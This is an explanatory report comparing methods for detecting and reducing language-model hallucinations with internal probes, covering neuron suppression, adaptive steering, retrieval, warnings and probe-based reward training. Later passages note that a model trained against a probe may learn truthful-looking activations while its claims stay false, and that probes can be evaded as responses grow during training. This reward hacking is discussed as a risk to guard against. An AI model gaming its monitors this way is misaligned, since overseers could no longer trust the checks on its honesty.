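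These numbers are for one comparison. Testing six kinds of request at four strengths makes 24 comparisons. With a 5% risk of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one is about 71% if the comparisons are independent. Vankadaru and colleagues addressed this with a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. At the strictest threshold for 24 comparisons, the paired test would need about 6,100 questions. Choosing one strength beforehand leaves six comparisons and lowers that to about 4,800.

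A correction of this kind also makes real damage harder to detect, so it suits claims of benefit better than checks for harm. When checking for harm, the operator needs evidence that any loss is small, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't provide it. If the edit changed 4% of the answers on a 500-question test but left the score the same, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 1.8 percentage points to a gain of the same size. With 3,100 questions, the interval would extend about 0.7 points either way, which would rule out a one-point loss.

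Long answers are harder to compare claim by claim, because the original and changed models will make different claims. Testers can instead compare the share of false claims in the two models' answers to each prompt. They also need to check that the changed model hasn't lowered that share by writing only safe generalities.

In a live test, each user normally sees only one version of the model, so answers from the two versions can't be compared in pairs. Detecting the one-point fall would then take about 25,600 checked answers from each group, and more if many came from the same people. A small live trial is therefore better for finding unexpected problems than for measuring a small loss of accuracy.

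### Intervening only when a detector fires

An operator could limit side effects by suppressing neurons only when a probe flags a likely hallucination. If the probe reads the activations just before the answer begins, the software can suppress the neurons before the model generates any of the answer.

The number of correct answers this would put at risk depends on where the operator sets the probe's cut-off. Vankadaru and colleagues report the probe's precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) at several levels of recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). Llama-3.1-8B answered 20.8% of their medical questions wrongly, or 208 in 1,000. The table shows what their figures imply for 1,000 answers.

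| Recall | Precision | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 104 | 74 | 104 |
| 70% | 51% | 146 | 138 | 62 |
| 80% | 47% | 166 | 187 | 42 |
| 90% | 41% | 187 | 264 | 21 |

At 90% recall, the probe flags a third of correct answers. The trade-off is especially poor for the last increase in recall, from 80% to 90%, which catches 21 more wrong answers but also flags 78 more correct ones. If the model abstained on every flagged question, a wrong answer would have to do nearly four times as much harm as a correct answer does good for that increase to be worthwhile.

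False alarms become a larger share of the flags as a model improves. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to only 5% of questions, and a probe still catches 90% of them and flags a third of the correct answers. In 1,000 answers, the probe would catch 45 errors and flag about 317 correct answers, so about one flag in eight would mark an actual error.

The same effect can make a detector for a poor model look good. PMC-LLaMA's probe had a precision of 74% at 90% recall, but the model was wrong 57% of the time. The probe also flagged 43% of the model's correct answers, a larger share than Llama's probe did.

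These figures also may not hold for questions unlike those used to train the probe, since *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found that such detectors often transfer poorly. Applying Vankadaru and colleagues' steering only to flagged questions would limit any damage but correct few answers, because the steering had no reliable benefit.

A more flexible approach chooses a different change for each input. *LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate program by trial and error to choose a group of neurons, a type of change (such as scaling, zeroing or adding noise) and its strength. The system learns which neurons in each group are generally useful to change, then weights them by how much they appear to matter for the current input. The change is temporary and does not alter the model's weights.

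In Llama 2 7B, LLM-CAS raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 41.6% to 44.3%. On TruthfulQA, the share of replies judged true rose from 66.8% to 75.1%, but the share judged informative fell from 99.5% to 94.2%. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore have come from less informative replies.

The adaptive system raised average accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks from 68.8% to 73.7%. Accuracy was 68.8% with randomly chosen neurons, so the choice of neurons mattered. But a fixed steering vector did almost as well, at 73.4%. Most of the gain came from a task that involves choosing the right ending for a story, which has little to do with hallucination.

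The program's inputs include a hallucination score and other scores for the unmodified answer. In training, the system can calculate such scores for multiple-choice questions from the correct option. A deployed system has no answer key, so it would need another model to score the first answer, and it would inherit that model's errors.

### Using the signal without changing the neurons

A false alarm does less harm if it triggers a search, so an operator could send flagged questions to a retrieval system. With Llama's probe at 90% recall, this would mean about 450 searches for every 1,000 questions, and 21 wrong answers would get no search.

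Suppose retrieval corrects 70% of the 187 wrong answers and spoils 2% of the 264 correct ones. It would then correct about 131 answers and spoil about five. Abstaining on the same questions would remove all the wrong answers but also lose all the correct ones. The actual rates would depend on the documents, and an operator would have to measure them, but retrieval, unlike suppression, can supply a missing fact.

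Another option is to leave the answer alone and show a warning beside it. This takes little extra compute because the probe uses activations the model has already computed. Vankadaru and colleagues consider informing the user a practical use of the signal, though they caution against treating a high AUROC as a safety guarantee. With 41% precision, most warnings would appear beside correct answers, and users might learn to ignore them. Raising the probe's threshold would make the warnings more reliable but lower recall, leaving more false answers unmarked.

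### Training with the signal as a reward

The most promising results come from using the internal signal to train the model and check its answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 12B on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled individual claims as supported or hallucinated, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

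When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Gemma also checked whether the text was readable and on topic, so that gibberish that happened to score well on the probes couldn't earn a full reward.

| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
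| Trained model, no monitoring | 10% |
| Original model, with monitoring and corrections inserted in the answer | About 31% |
| Trained model, with monitoring and inserted corrections | About 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections | 58% |

Most of the 58% therefore depends on a monitor that runs while the model writes. Inserting corrections into an unfinished answer also made later claims more accurate, and this effect accounted for 35 of the 58 points. The trained weights alone gave 10%. The model still made almost as many claims per answer (63.4, down from 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer.

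The monitor had a precision of 85% and a recall of 56%. For every 100 hallucinated claims, it caught 56 and flagged about ten true claims. Of the 56, the best version corrected about 12, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24. The monitor balanced catching hallucinations against flagging true claims much better than Llama's probe did on medical questions, but the error rates, tasks and types of probe all differed.

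The side effects appear small. Most benchmark scores changed by a point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. This drop is unlikely to be chance if the researchers used all of the roughly 14,000 test questions. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections caused the rest of an answer to degenerate. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a systematic mistake in its fact-checking could affect both. The researchers did check some labels by hand.

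Prasad and colleagues spent only about $3,800 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. But running costs are higher than for suppression, because the operator has to monitor every answer and generate corrections, up to 32 for each flagged claim in the best version.

The main risk is that training a model to score well on a probe can ruin the probe. The model might learn to produce activations that look truthful while its claims stay false. In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore had no effect on the score, and it could earn a higher one only by writing different text. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations afterwards, though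 the researchers accept that longer training might still defeat this safeguard.

Other experiments show how the signal can fail. In their Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy found a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. When they added the probe to the training reward, the model's performance collapsed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training, and that a probe that could focus on particular parts of a response was more robust.

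Training can make an existing probe less reliable even if the training doesn't use the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Nabi that reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, although a newly fitted probe was still accurate. In the paper's own experiments, however, a probe fitted before training and left unchanged was still informative after the models had begun to give the same verdict every time. An operator should therefore test the old probe on fresh labelled answers after each update, and refit it if necessary.

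Like suppression, training a model to hallucinate less has to generalise. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy, and improved results on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading capabilities. But Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A retrained model therefore needs the same tests as one with suppressed neurons, using unfamiliar questions, documents and stories.
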